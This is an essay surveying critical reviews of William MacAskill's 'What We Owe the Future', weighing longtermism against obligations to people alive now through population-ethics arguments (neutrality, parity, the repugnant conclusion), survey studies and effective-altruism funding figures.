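# Critical reviews of "What We Owe the Future": do obligations to people alive now come first?

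## What the book argues and how it was received

*What We Owe the Future* is a book by William MacAskill, a Scottish moral philosopher at the University of Oxford. In it he defends longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is one of the key moral priorities of our time. Basic Books published it in the United States on 16 August 2022. Oneworld followed in Britain in September, adding the subtitle *A Million-Year View*.

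MacAskill helped found effective altruism, the research field and movement that seeks the most effective ways to help others. Plant (2023) recounts in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* that MacAskill once took this to mean helping the global poor, until others persuaded him of longtermism. Much of the dispute over the book concerns that change of priorities, and whether the claims of people alive now come before those of people who may never exist.

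### The three premises

MacAskill's case is that future people count, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives go better. He calls these premises simple and not particularly controversial, and says taking them seriously would amount to a moral revolution.

MacAskill supports the first with a story about broken glass. A hiker shatters a bottle on a trail, and if the hiker leaves the shards there, a child will later cut herself badly. MacAskill asks whether it matters if this happens in a week, a decade or a century, and answers that "harm is harm, whenever it occurs". Plant notes that MacAskill borrowed the case from Derek Parfit, the philosopher whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped most later work on future generations. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2022) repeats a sharper version from an online forum. The hiker comes back ten years later, sees a child cut herself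 on the same glass, and asks how old she is. She is eight, so she did not exist when the bottle broke, but it would be absurd for the hiker to feel excused by that.

The story makes a good case that the date of a harm is irrelevant and that we can wrong someone who does not exist yet. But the child in it will exist whatever the hiker does about the glass, so the story has no bearing on whether bringing her into existence was good. Bykvist makes the same distinction in *What We Owe The Future*, an academic review that shares the book's title. Someone can take full account of the future people whose existence is not up to us and still be indifferent to whether additional people come to exist.

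The second premise rests on estimates of how many people are still to come. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, about a million years, and the population stays at its current size, there will be about eighty trillion future people, or ten thousand for each person now alive. The earth may stay habitable for 500 million years, and Alexander estimates 50 quadrillion future people in that case. Humanity could also end much sooner. MacAskill accounts for this by using expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. By that method, even a 10 per cent chance of lasting 500 million years adds 50 million years to humanity's life expectancy.

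MacAskill's clearest evidence for the third premise is climate change. Natural processes will take hundreds of thousands of years to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, and on a medium-low emissions path sea level would be ten to twenty metres higher in ten thousand years. So people do predictably affect the distant future. Cutting emissions also helps people alive today, since air pollution from fossil fuels kills about 3.6 million of them a year. In a case like this, nobody has to decide whose interests come first. The choice is harder when the two groups compete for the same money, or when nobody can foresee the long-run effect, which is Plant's main worry.

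### Longtermism and strong longtermism

Strong longtermism, a much more demanding view, holds that effects on the far future determine what we ought to do. MacAskill defended it in a 2021 paper with Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, and Bykvist reports that MacAskill still thinks the case for it is strong. He does not defend it in the book, where he calls the future only "a key moral priority".

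The difference matters a good deal to people alive now. A strong longtermist choosing between malaria nets and pandemic research would compare their effects over the very long run, and the children the nets protect this year would hardly affect the choice. MacAskill's book asks for less. He argues that we should do much more for future generations than we do now, but he keeps several parts of ordinary morality. In his view, we may give extra weight to people because of our relation to them, we should not violate rights for the sake of a better future, and nobody has a duty to bring more happy people into existence.

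Bykvist doubts that MacAskill can keep the claim this modest. If our overall duty were to maximise the expected sum of well-being across all generations, we should accept huge sacrifices today for a very small chance of an extremely happy or populous far future. MacAskill avoids this by treating the duty as one among several, but he does not say how much weight it has against the others. He advises people who are unsure which moral theory is right to consider how much is at stake under each, which favours whichever theory involves the largest numbers.

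Some reviewers still credited MacAskill with the bolder thesis. City Journal's reviewer defined longtermism as the view that we ought to maximise the total good in the world's future, which is more than MacAskill asserts. Alexander more carefully notes that MacAskill never says outright that the future deserves more of our energy than the present, though the book's logic suggests it. The book states only the modest thesis, but Bykvist seems right that little in the reasoning behind it would stop a reader from accepting the bolder one.

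### Survival and trajectory

MacAskill describes two ways to improve the long-term future: ensuring that civilisation survives, which increases the quantity of future life, and changing its trajectory, which increases the quality. City Journal's reviewer pictures a graph of quality of life over time, on which the area under the curve is the good in the future. A civilisation that lasts a thousand years at a quality of 50 has an area of 50,000, and doubling either its length or its quality would double the area.

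The middle of the book follows this division. Under trajectory, MacAskill mainly fears "value lock-in", in which a single set of values, perhaps entrenched by advanced AI, persists for an extremely long time. Under survival, he covers engineered pathogens, the collapse of civilisation and long technological stagnation. He then asks whether more future life is a good thing, in a chapter on population ethics and another on whether the future is likely to be worth having. The last part gives advice on causes, careers and donations.

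The book's order makes it hard to see how much depends on the population-ethics chapter. Alexander retells a comparison of Parfit's that shows this. Suppose a world of ten billion people could have peace, a war that kills nine billion of them, or a war that kills all ten. If only deaths count, the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was bigger, because the second also prevents everyone who would have lived afterwards from existing. That reasoning holds only if their absence is a loss. If it isn't, the second war is worse only because it kills another billion people and ruins whatever the first war's survivors would have cared about.

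MacAskill openly says that population ethics "greatly affects how we should evaluate the end of civilisation", as quoted in Schliesser (2023), *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*. Schliesser, a hostile reader, replies that people can want civilisation to continue for other reasons, such as the arts and sciences or the elimination of hunger, without adding up anyone's well-being. That is a fair point about why survival matters, but those reasons would not easily support the enormous stakes MacAskill has in mind.

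In a magazine summary of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes preventing extinction as a way to benefit future people, by making sure "that they have a life at all". Bykvist disagrees, arguing that nobody is better off existing than not existing, so creating a happy life does not benefit the person who lives it. Helping people ordinarily means making things better for someone. Counting an uncreated life as a moral loss would significantly revise common-sense morality, and Bykvist thinks this idea deserves to be called revolutionary more than the three premises do.

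### The terms of population ethics

Population ethics is the study of choices that affect who will exist, how many people there will be and how well they will live. Its main positions are easiest to compare using a scale on which 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and 100 is the best life possible.

The intuition of neutrality is the view that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. On this view, if a couple decide against having a child who would have had a good life, the world loses nothing except any happiness the child might have brought to others. Plant quotes a 1973 slogan from the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wanted to make people happier but was indifferent to whether extra happy people are created. Many who share this intuition also think it is bad to create a miserable life, and philosophers call this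 combination the Asymmetry. MacAskill thinks any argument that creating a miserable life is bad would equally support the claim that creating a happy one is good. Vinding replies in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* that some arguments support only the first claim. One is that suffering is a problem for whoever suffers, while a pleasure that never occurs deprives nobody if nobody exists to miss it.

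On the total view, an outcome is as good as the sum of the well-being in it, so adding happy lives improves it. Ten people with a well-being of 80 each total 800, and twenty people at 50 total 1,000, so the second outcome is better even though each life in it is worse. This view implies the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

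Alexander shows how a series of harmless-looking steps leads there:

- World A has five billion people at 100.
- World B has the same five billion at 100 and another five billion at 80, who take nothing from the first group. It seems at least as good as A.
- World C has ten billion people, all at 95. The average in B was 90, so C is both more equal and happier on average, and it seems better than B.

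The same two moves lead from C to a bigger and slightly less happy world, and they can be repeated from there. Alexander stops at a trillion people at 0.01, but they total only 10 billion units against World A's 500 billion, so on the total view World A is still better. It would take more than 50 trillion people at that level to change the ranking. Correcting the number doesn't make the conclusion more attractive, and Alexander refuses the first step and stays in World A. MacAskill was one of twenty-nine philosophers who signed a public statement that a theory's implying the repugnant conclusion is not a decisive reason to reject it.

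A critical level is the amount of well-being a new life must exceed before adding it makes the world better. We subtract that amount from each life's well-being and add up the results. With the level at 5, a new life at 80 contributes 75 and a life at 0.01 contributes minus 4.99, so adding the crowd of barely tolerable lives makes the world far worse. But adding a hundred people at 3, whose lives are modestly good for them, lowers the total by 200, while adding one person in misery at minus 50 lowers it by 55, so creating the miserable person counts as the better choice. Alexander reports that MacAskill raises this objection to quality thresholds.

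The non-identity problem is a separate difficulty. Choices that affect the far future also change who will exist, so they seem to benefit or harm nobody in particular. In Plant's example, a government policy causes Bob to be born instead of Angela. The policy is not worse for Angela, who never exists, and Plant doubts that existing is better for Bob than not existing. On the total view, the policy can still be better for the world if Bob's life would be happier than Angela's. The problem applies to trajectory changes as well as extinction, because a reform large enough to redirect civilisation will also change who is born.

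MacAskill leans towards the total view, but because he might be wrong he also gives some credence to rival theories, and he arrives at what he calls a "low but positive critical level". The reasoning comes from Greaves and Ord, who in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* weight each theory's verdict by one's credence in it. They show that as the number of lives at stake grows, this method pushes towards the conclusions of the total and critical-level views, even for someone who thinks those views unlikely to be true. This is because the stakes on the total view rise with every extra life, while on a view that looks only at average well-being they can never exceed the range of a single life. Vinding objects that the calculation appears to leave out asymmetric views, and that including them could change the result substantially.

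Reviewers disagree about how far this position differs from the total view. Plant treats the two as practically identical when the critical level is low. Bykvist describes a sum "possibly adjusted" by a critical level, and says that MacAskill argues for it only tentatively. Alexander leaves the level out and portrays MacAskill as agreeing to create as many people as possible at a happiness of 0.001. This overstates MacAskill's position, since any critical level above 0.001 would make such a world bad, and he denies that anyone must have children. Plant's simplification matters little for extinction, though, because if future lives would be anywhere near 80, subtracting a critical level of 5 from each leaves the loss almost as large.

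### Reception

Democracy Journal's *The Long Long Long Run* calls the book's launch "the splashiest arrival of a philosophy book in recent memory". It came with a *Time* cover, a *New Yorker* profile and an appearance on *The Daily Show*, and Alexander recalls that leading effective altruists had asked supporters in March to pre-order copies. Even Crary (2023), a hostile philosopher, describes the media attention as largely positive. Oliver Burkeman, in the *Guardian* on 25 August 2022, called the book "the most inspiring book on 'ethical living' I've ever read". A day later, in the *Wall Street Journal*, Barton Swaim complained of "highfalutin truisms" and "cockamamie analogies" and said MacAskill owed his readers an apology. Much of the other criticism was about temperament as well as argument. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* found "wild-eyed techno-optimism", and the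 philosopher Regina Rini, in the *Times Literary Supplement*, judged the book "more clever than wise". Bykvist's overall impression was positive, despite his doubts about the philosophy. Kieran Setiya, in the *Boston Review* on 15 August 2022, called the book instructive and intelligent but questioned the axioms behind its arithmetic. Christine Emba, in the *Washington Post*, thought that caring about the future was a convenient way to avoid people in need now. Plant, in *Utilitas* on 14 August 2023, wrote that he had wanted to share MacAskill's enthusiasm and found the book a joy to read, but the case did not persuade him.

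## Kieran Setiya: does creating happy people make the world better?

Setiya, who teaches philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts *The New Moral Mathematics* from MacAskill's arithmetic but assumes a population a tenth of today's, which still leaves eight trillion people to come. He grants that MacAskill's three premises are simple and that most people who worry about climate change would accept them. But MacAskill also concludes that we should try to make future civilisation big, and Setiya thinks this depends on "contentious, counterintuitive claims" in population ethics.

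Setiya asks whether, if we want to benefit others as much as we can, we should count the happiness of people who will exist only if we bring them about. This is a question about altruism, and he doesn't accuse MacAskill of simply being a utilitarian. Utilitarianism, the theory that we must maximise total well-being, would require us to kill innocent people if that did enough good, and Setiya accepts that effective altruists can reject it.

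### Extinction and the people who would follow

City Journal reports that Setiya finds it natural to think a disaster killing 99 per cent of people would be almost as bad as one killing everyone. MacAskill, like Parfit in his comparison of the two wars, thinks extinction would be far worse. With eight billion people alive, the smaller disaster kills 7.92 billion and extinction kills another 80 million, so if only deaths count, extinction is about 1 per cent worse. If the survivors would have eight trillion descendants and those lives count too, extinction is roughly a thousand times worse. Setiya's judgement fits neutrality but doesn't prove it, since MacAskill could reply that nobody can picture eight trillion lives.

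Someone who is neutral about extra lives can still care about "the continuation of the human story", a phrase Long Now Boston quotes alongside its recommendation of Setiya's review. So until someone explains the feeling that extinction would be the worst outcome, it is weak evidence on whether creating happy people makes the world better. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, argues that the philosopher Jeff McMahan's explanation lacks a crucial step, which McMahan may think his arguments against the Asymmetry already supply.

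MacAskill also appeals to his nephews and nieces, whose happy lives seem to him to make the world better. Setiya answers that we should welcome someone's existence once they are born, but that this doesn't mean we should have seen their birth as an improvement beforehand. City Journal's reviewer asks how adding something good, with nothing bad alongside it, could fail to be an improvement. One possible reply is that we welcome a particular person, and before conception there is nobody in particular to welcome. A couple can predict that they will be glad of any child they have, and that no child will miss out if they have none.

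MacAskill's calm is what alarms Setiya most. Belshaw reproduces the passage in *Population ethics*. In 2022 the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to show how close humanity is to catastrophe, stood at 100 seconds to midnight, the closest it had ever been. Yet MacAskill, relying on a study he commissioned, thinks society would probably survive even a nuclear war that killed 99 per cent of us. He also says that the heat would stay below "lethal limits for crops in most regions" even if the world warmed by fifteen degrees. Setiya finds this shocking and cites the journalist Mark Lynas, who warns that at six degrees of warming the oceans would lose their oxygen and could release enough methane to feed firestorms. He adds that the world was last six degrees warmer 251 million years ago, when more than 90 per cent of species died out.

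That last comparison is wrong. The early Eocene, about 50 million years ago, was at least ten degrees warmer than preindustrial times and had no such mass extinction, though life then had far longer to adjust. Setiya also cuts MacAskill's sentence short. As quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), the sentence begins with "my best guess" and describes an "extreme transition". Schliesser (2022), in *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, quotes MacAskill saying that even seven to ten degrees would do enormous harm in the tropics, and that this would be "a colossal injustice". MacAskill does care about the victims, but he is mainly asking whether civilisation would survive. Knowing that it would survive won't much reassure someone who thinks the deaths of 99 per cent of people are nearly as bad as extinction.

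### Three outcomes and parity

MacAskill's most developed argument against neutrality concerns a couple deciding whether to have a child. As Wolfendale (2022), in *practical reasoning*, retells it, the mother has a vitamin deficiency. If she conceives now, her child will have migraines. If she takes supplements first, she will have a different child without them. Hyde (2023) notes that MacAskill credits the argument to the philosopher John Broome. We can put numbers on it, using the scale on which 100 is the best life possible:

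- A: the couple have no child.
- B: they have a child whose well-being is 60.
- C: they have a different child, whose well-being is 80.

Suppose everyone else is equally well off in A, B and C, and that neutrality means adding a good life leaves the world exactly as good as before. Then B and C are each exactly as good as A, so they are as good as each other. But C is clearly better than B, so neutrality in this sense must be false.

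This argument works only if both children have good lives. Hyde retells it with a life of suffering in place of B, which makes it much weaker, because anyone who accepts the Asymmetry already thinks creating such a life is bad.

Setiya avoids this problem by denying that neutrality means equality. In his view, staying childless and having a child whose life goes well enough are on a par. Two options are on a par, in the sense the philosopher Ruth Chang developed, when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Setiya compares this to choosing a career. Being a philosopher may be on a par with being a poet whether the philosophy job pays $60,000 or $80,000, even though the job is better at the higher salary. In the same way, B and C can each be on a par with A while C is better than B.

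This answers the argument as it stands. "Better than" is still transitive, meaning that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Setiya only has to deny that "on a par with" is transitive, and the career example makes that plausible.

Wolfendale offers another response, which doesn't require ranking A. He suggests that the couple may have a conditional obligation, so that if they have a child, they should have the one without migraines. He makes a similar point about the non-identity problem. MacAskill thinks that because climate policies change who is born, neutrality would make all climate policies equally worthwhile. Wolfendale replies that we can have obligations to "those that come after us", whoever they turn out to be. The migraine and climate cases are good evidence that happier future people are better than less happy ones, but much weaker evidence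 that happy people are better than no people.

### Can a new life cancel out a loss?

Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, had already considered this defence of the intuition of neutrality. He shares the intuition and agrees that the three outcomes alone don't refute it, provided that "neither better nor worse" doesn't mean "equally good". But he thinks a neutral addition should leave other gains and losses as they were, and under parity it doesn't. He calls this kind of neutrality "greedy".

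Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, gives an example in which every life above level 0 is good for the person living it, and levels 1 and 3 both fall in the neutral range, where adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse.

| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 4 | never exists |
| Q | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| S | 3 | 3 | never exists |

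The comparison that matters is between P and R. In R, Eve has lost a unit of well-being and Cain has come into existence. Since Eve's loss is bad and Cain's existence is neutral, R ought to be worse than P. But it isn't:

1. Q only adds Cain to P at a neutral level, so P is not better than Q.
2. R is better than Q, because it has a higher total and is more equal.
3. If P were better than R, it would also be better than Q, which step 1 rules out. So P is not better than R.
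4. P is better than S, because Eve is better off. If R were better than P, it would also be better than S, but R only adds Cain to S at a neutral level. So R is not better than P.

Neither world is better, and Cain's existence cancels out Eve's loss. Broome applies this to climate change. Global warming will kill tens of millions of people, but it will also change how many people ever live, and that effect will continue for generations. If those changes are neutral in the greedy way, they could cancel out the killing, and we would have to say that global warming is probably not bad. Broome thinks this is absurd, and he gives up neutrality as a claim about goodness.

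Rabinowicz replies that "neutral" has two meanings. It can mean that an addition doesn't change the world's value, in which case it shouldn't affect anything else. It can also mean that the addition, by itself, makes the world neither better nor worse. Rabinowicz defends only this weaker claim, and greediness is no objection to it. Qizilbash, in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, agrees that Broome adds a requirement to the core intuition.

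Rabinowicz says two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. Someone who sets the neutral level at 1 subtracts 1 from the value of each life, which gives P a value of 5 and R a value of 6, so they prefer R. Someone who sets it at 3 gets 1 for P and 0 for R, so they prefer P. Broome objects that opposite preferences are fine in matters of taste but not in morality. Qizilbash answers that public morality may not require any particular preference about whether a child is born.

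Another of Broome's objections applies to Setiya's analogy. Poetry and philosophy have different kinds of value, so it makes sense that we can't weigh them precisely, but adding a person seems to involve only one kind. Qizilbash points out that an excellent French meal and an excellent Italian one can be on a par even if pleasure is the only value. On his preferred account, though, things on a par are roughly equal, and any significant improvement to one makes it better than the other. Going from 60 to 80 looks significant, so B and C might not both be on a par with A. Qizilbash thinks the account can allow a wider range, and Rabinowicz's version doesn't have this problem.

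The reply to Broome is sound, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped neutrality would protect people who already exist. In a larger example from Rabinowicz, Adam and Eve start at 30 and 40, then fall to 3 each while a hundred new people come into existence at 3. The total rises from 70 to 306, so the change is an improvement on the total view, but neither better nor worse on the parity view. Rabinowicz admits that the argument is less compelling here, because each new person gains so little compared with what Adam and Eve lose. He adds that Broome's theory handles the case no better. Broome believes in a single neutral level but thinks its location is vague, so it is indeterminate whether the change is good or bad. Someone who is sure that Adam and Eve's losses make things worse needs a reason to put existing people first, and neutrality about new people doesn't provide one.

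### Chappell's reply

Richard Chappell, a philosopher sympathetic to utilitarianism, thinks Setiya offers a false choice between the total view and neutrality. Setiya dismisses the total view because it implies the repugnant conclusion, but mentions no problems with neutrality, which might leave readers thinking neutrality is common sense and has no drawbacks. Chappell thinks neutrality has three major problems.

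First, neutrality implies that a future utopia is no better than a lifeless rock. It even implies that a good enough party for everyone now alive could outweigh the extinction of all future life. Chappell suggests that readers who don't find this so bad, because they would be at the party, imagine Cleopatra making the decision two thousand years ago.

Second, if none of the people in either future exist yet, neutrality puts utopia merely on a par with the repugnant world, with its enormous population of lives barely worth living. Chappell wants a theory that ranks utopia above both the repugnant world and the rock. The total view ranks it above only the rock, and neutrality ranks it above neither. He has more hope for views on which extra lives add less value as the population grows, or on which excellence matters in its own right.

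Third, neutrality fails within a single life. A life could contain so many barely pleasant moments that their total value exceeded that of a century in utopia, yet it seems wrong to call that life better. We can't avoid this conclusion by being neutral about extra moments, because then an early death would be harmless. We need some other way of weighing quality against quantity, and Chappell asks why we shouldn't use the same method for populations.

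The barren rock example is a serious problem for Setiya. He can say that people now alive want humanity to continue, but that makes the value of utopia depend on what they happen to want. The argument about a single life is weaker, because an early death deprives someone of the years they would have had, while nobody loses anything by not being conceived. Still, that argument shows that there must be ways to resist the repugnant conclusion other than neutrality.

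One commenter called the Cleopatra example misleading, because people's wish not to die is a reason not to kill them but not obviously a reason to create them. Chappell answered that he meant people's gladness at having come into existence. The commenter replied that when we imagine Cleopatra preventing our existence, we picture losing something we already have, whereas people who never exist lose nothing, and that someone can enjoy life and still not mind if some later generation decides to be the last. The commenter also disliked Chappell's talk of "extinguishing" future life, since we wouldn't normally say a couple who choose not to have children are extinguishing their family line.

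Another commenter thought a party was too trivial a sacrifice, and asked about cases where existing people would lose their freedom or their lives so that new people could be created. Chappell agreed that morality doesn't require such extreme sacrifices, but said this is because we may give some priority to ourselves and those close to us. He pointed out that we may keep our organs while accepting that it would be good for a patient to receive them. He also thought we have more reason to give a lollipop to Ann, who exists, than to create Ben and give him one, because we want what is good for Ann for her own sake as well as wanting the world to be better. This view puts existing people first while still valuing new people, which parity alone can't do.

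Chappell defended Setiya's view against a complaint that it violates transitivity, saying that the whole point of parity is that it isn't meant to be transitive. Chappell still rejects neutrality, but because of what it implies about utopia, not because of the A, B, C argument.

### Value and duty

After giving up neutrality, Broome points out that even if creating happy people makes the world better, it doesn't follow that anyone has a duty to create them. A couple may be able to improve the world by having a child and still do nothing wrong if they decide not to. He thinks this may be part of what people mean when they say that having children is neutral.

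MacAskill says that creating happy people is good, but he denies that anyone has a duty to have children. Kathleen Stock, a philosopher reviewing the book in UnHerd, misses this distinction. She lists among its "quirky and surprising moral imperatives" that "we have a duty to have more children" if we can give them happy lives, and that we should explore settling space to house them. She treats effective altruism as "austerely consequentialist" and infers that we must do whatever would be best. MacAskill rejects that inference in the book. Hyde also reads MacAskill as saying that we "ought to have children", though this could mean only that having them is good. Stock's worry would be fairer if she predicted that readers who accept his arithmetic will feel pressure to have children, whatever he says about duty.

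### Do most people share the intuition?

Setiya arrives at a broader claim about ethics. City Journal quotes him as saying that morality isn't made by us, since we can't just decide what is right, but that "it's made for us". He thinks morality rests on our common humanity, which an artificial intelligence couldn't share. Other philosophers think moral facts would hold even if humans had never existed. If Setiya is right, what people ordinarily feel about creating new lives should carry some weight, though whether they feel neutral is an open question.

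Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, tested this with Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read about a couple with two children who are unsure whether to have a third, then judged whether various facts would be moral reasons for or against having the child, or irrelevant. Two of the facts were that the child would have an especially happy life and that the child would have an especially miserable one. Nearly three-quarters of participants counted the happy life as a reason in favour and the miserable life as a reason against. Only 12.5 per cent of the 232 participants in one version of the survey, and 15.1 per cent of the 186 in another, gave the answers that fit the Asymmetry.

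Spears asked about reasons, not about what is permissible, so a participant could count the child's happiness as a reason to have the child and still think the couple free not to. He also didn't ask anyone to weigh that happiness against a loss to someone already alive.

Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that the survey doesn't isolate the intuition. A happy child would probably bring joy to the family. The couple are also undecided, perhaps because they fear the child will be ill or unhappy, and learning that the child will be happy removes that fear. The child's joy might also offset reasons against having the child without being a reason to create anyone. Participants who thought any of these things would probably have chosen "reason in favour", because the only other options were "reason against" and "irrelevant". Some may also have had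 religious reasons.

Spears tried to address the first problem in a later study by telling some participants that everyone else would be equally well off either way, which made no difference to their answers. But Aaron points out that support was much lower in the later studies, which asked about quality of life on a scale from 0 to 10. Even for a child at 10, no more than about 47 per cent counted it as a reason in favour, so the figure of three-quarters seems less reliable.

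In *Reply to Aaron*, Spears (2022) accepts that the true proportion of people who share the intuition behind the Asymmetry is probably not one of the numbers in his paper. He says he was testing the claim that a robust and widely shared intuition supports the Asymmetry, not trying to prove the Asymmetry false. Whether a quarter, a half or three-quarters of people share the intuition, he thinks the support is too patchy to outweigh well-supported principles that conflict with it. He also doubts that an intuition is ordinary if it takes so much philosophical care to bring out. This is a fair reply to anyone who defends neutrality only as common sense, but it doesn't answer Setiya's argument about parity, which concerns whether neutrality is coherent.

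MacAskill cites a different study, from 2022, in which participants were as positive about creating a happy person as they were negative about creating an unhappy one. In *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, Vinding objects that this is true of only one question in the survey. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the study for The Unjournal, has only weak confidence in the result. He expects people's answers to depend on which populations they can choose between, and thinks they may favor the Asymmetry more when it would help them avoid the repugnant conclusion.

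## Christine Emba and the charge that longtermism neglects people alive now

Christine Emba, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, suggests that longtermists' interest in future people lets them neglect people alive now. In a 2022 column quoted by City Journal, she says longtermists "don't have to dirty their hands" with living people in need, or criticise the systems that made them successful. She calls the future "a much more pleasant sandbox" than an existing community, because people who don't exist yet can't complain or interfere. In the Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, who direct an initiative on artificial intelligence and equality, quote a more measured verdict from Emba. She found longtermism compelling at first, but thought that "as a value system, its practical implications are worrisome".

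Her charge combines four claims:

- Money spent on the far future is money not spent on people in need today.
- We owe living people something that we don't owe people who may never exist.
- Future people can't object to what others do in their name, which is convenient for those others.
- Longtermism serves the interests of its wealthy donors.

A reader can accept any one of these and reject the others. Longtermism could suit billionaires perfectly and still be true, for example.

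### Does the future take money from the present?

Kaspersen and Wallach point out that nobody can spend the same money on both a future pandemic and today's preventable diseases. As an absurd case, they imagine a plan to devote a quarter of all human resources to stopping asteroids, with governments requisitioning factories to make missile parts. They agree that asteroid defence deserves some resources but disagree with MacAskill about how much, and they don't suggest an amount.

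Alexander Zaitchik, in The New Republic, fears that longtermism would hurt the poor. He quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who argued in 2013 that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. Beckstead reasoned that rich countries produce more of the innovation that shapes the far future. Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, notes that Beckstead later denied that lives in rich countries are worth more in themselves, and said that public health should generally put worse-off countries first. His original argument still illustrates how longtermism could neglect people alive now. If effects on the far future determine all priorities, a living person's claim to help depends on how useful their survival is to later generations.

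That worry applies to strong longtermism. In Democracy Journal, Rob Reich and Lorenzo Manuali argue that MacAskill hides this view behind a milder one in his book. In a 2019 paper, MacAskill and Greaves wrote that we can often begin by ignoring an action's effects over its first hundred or even thousand years, using them as little more than tie-breakers. MacAskill asks for much less in the book, so Reich and Manuali conclude that he must hold either a radical view or a commonsense one that needs no new name.

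Critics have some evidence that MacAskill chose his words with an audience in mind. In a 2019 forum post, he preferred the weaker definition of longtermism partly because most people would find it attractive. But there are many positions between common sense and ignoring the next thousand years. For example, someone could want governments to spend ten times as much on preventing pandemics and still want them to buy malaria nets.

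How effective altruists divide their money tests the charge more directly. Global health received nearly all of the money in 2012 and an estimated 54 per cent in 2022. *Historical EA funding data*, which sorts grants by cause, calls its 2022 estimates "a bit speculative" because they include a guess about a new fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

The movement's largest grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, had a similar balance. Berger (2023) reports in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that it recommended more than $650 million in grants in 2022. According to *Update on our planned allocation*, it set aside $350 million that year for the recommendations of GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar.

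Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimates where the money went in 2025. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) gives separate figures for Coefficient Giving.

| Funding in 2025 | Source | Total | Global health | Catastrophic or long-term risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
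| All effective giving | Moore | $2 billion | 50% | 30% |
| Coefficient Giving | Moore | $1 billion | 35% | 50% |
| Coefficient Giving | Jacobin | $840 million | 18% | 58% |
| All except Coefficient Giving | Moore | $1 billion | 70% | 10% |

Coefficient Giving spent roughly $500 million on long-term risks according to both sources, but their figures for its global health spending differ by about $200 million. Even with Jacobin's lower figure, global health would receive about $840 million across the whole movement, compared with about $600 million for catastrophic risks. So effective altruists as a group haven't abandoned the global poor, although their largest funder now gives more to long-term causes.

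The money has not moved steadily in one direction either. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) calculated that global health funding fell by 9 per cent between 2022 and 2024, while longtermist funding fell by 13 per cent. In 2025 the share going to catastrophic risks rose from about 20 to 30 per cent. But GiveWell, which sends everything to global health, also grew from about $200 million a year to $490 million. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) answers the charge of neglect with GiveWell's estimate that it has saved about 340,000 lives, mostly of young children in poor countries.

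The trade-off is still real. In 2022 Open Philanthropy expected GiveWell to find at least $600 million in opportunities that were at least eight times as cost-effective as giving cash to the global poor. Open Philanthropy committed $350 million, explaining that its assets had shrunk, and significantly expanded its longtermist grants that year. Other donors could have made up some of the difference, but some of the longtermist money could have gone to people with urgent needs.

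Whether spending money on long-term risks neglects people alive now depends partly on which risks it addresses. A pandemic or an AI disaster could kill people alive today, and Reich and Manuali think concern for the present generation and the near future is enough to justify most of what MacAskill recommends. The funding figures wouldn't reassure Crary even if they all favoured global health. She thinks effective altruists' charity already neglects the injustices that keep people poor, and that buying more bed nets would leave them in place.

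### What do we owe the living?

City Journal's reviewer answers the critics with an argument from the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer thinks it would be monstrous to let a child drown in front of you to save an expensive shirt, and just as bad to keep money that would save a starving child in a distant country, because physical distance doesn't matter morally. The reviewer thinks the same is true of distance in time.

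This is a good reply to anyone who discounts future people just because they live later. But like the story of the broken glass, it doesn't answer Setiya's question about creating people. Singer himself draws a different practical conclusion. Crary quotes him as saying that helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely to improve the long-term future as almost anything else, and is worth doing anyway.

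Emba's claim about people alive now needs a defence of partiality, the view that we may give some people's interests extra weight because of our relationship to them. Most of us think we may do more for our own children than for strangers. It is harder to explain why a stranger in Ukraine should count for more than a stranger living a million years from now.

Riedener tries to explain it in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*. He imagines the United States choosing between helping Ukraine against Russia's invasion and slightly reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. He says that under strong longtermism, the 43 million Ukrainians are practically irrelevant to the decision. In practice, far more money went to Ukraine. He cites $68 billion in American aid to the country, against estimates of $10 million to $50 million a year spent worldwide on reducing existential risks from AI. Coefficient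 Giving's long-term grants alone are now about ten times the upper estimate.

Riedener first rejects the simplest explanation, that later goods matter less because they are later. If each year's goods counted for 99.99 per cent as much as the previous year's, our interests would count more than 10⁴³ times as much as those of people in a million years. Also, if the universe froze at midnight for a thousand years and nobody noticed, you would have just as much reason to buy your partner a present for their birthday tomorrow.

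Family ties, gratitude and friendship don't explain it either. They are reasons to do more for some people than for strangers, but we still owe strangers a lot. If far-future people counted as much as unrelated strangers do today, their numbers would outweigh everything else. Riedener therefore needs a reason to care less about far-future people than about living strangers, and he offers two.

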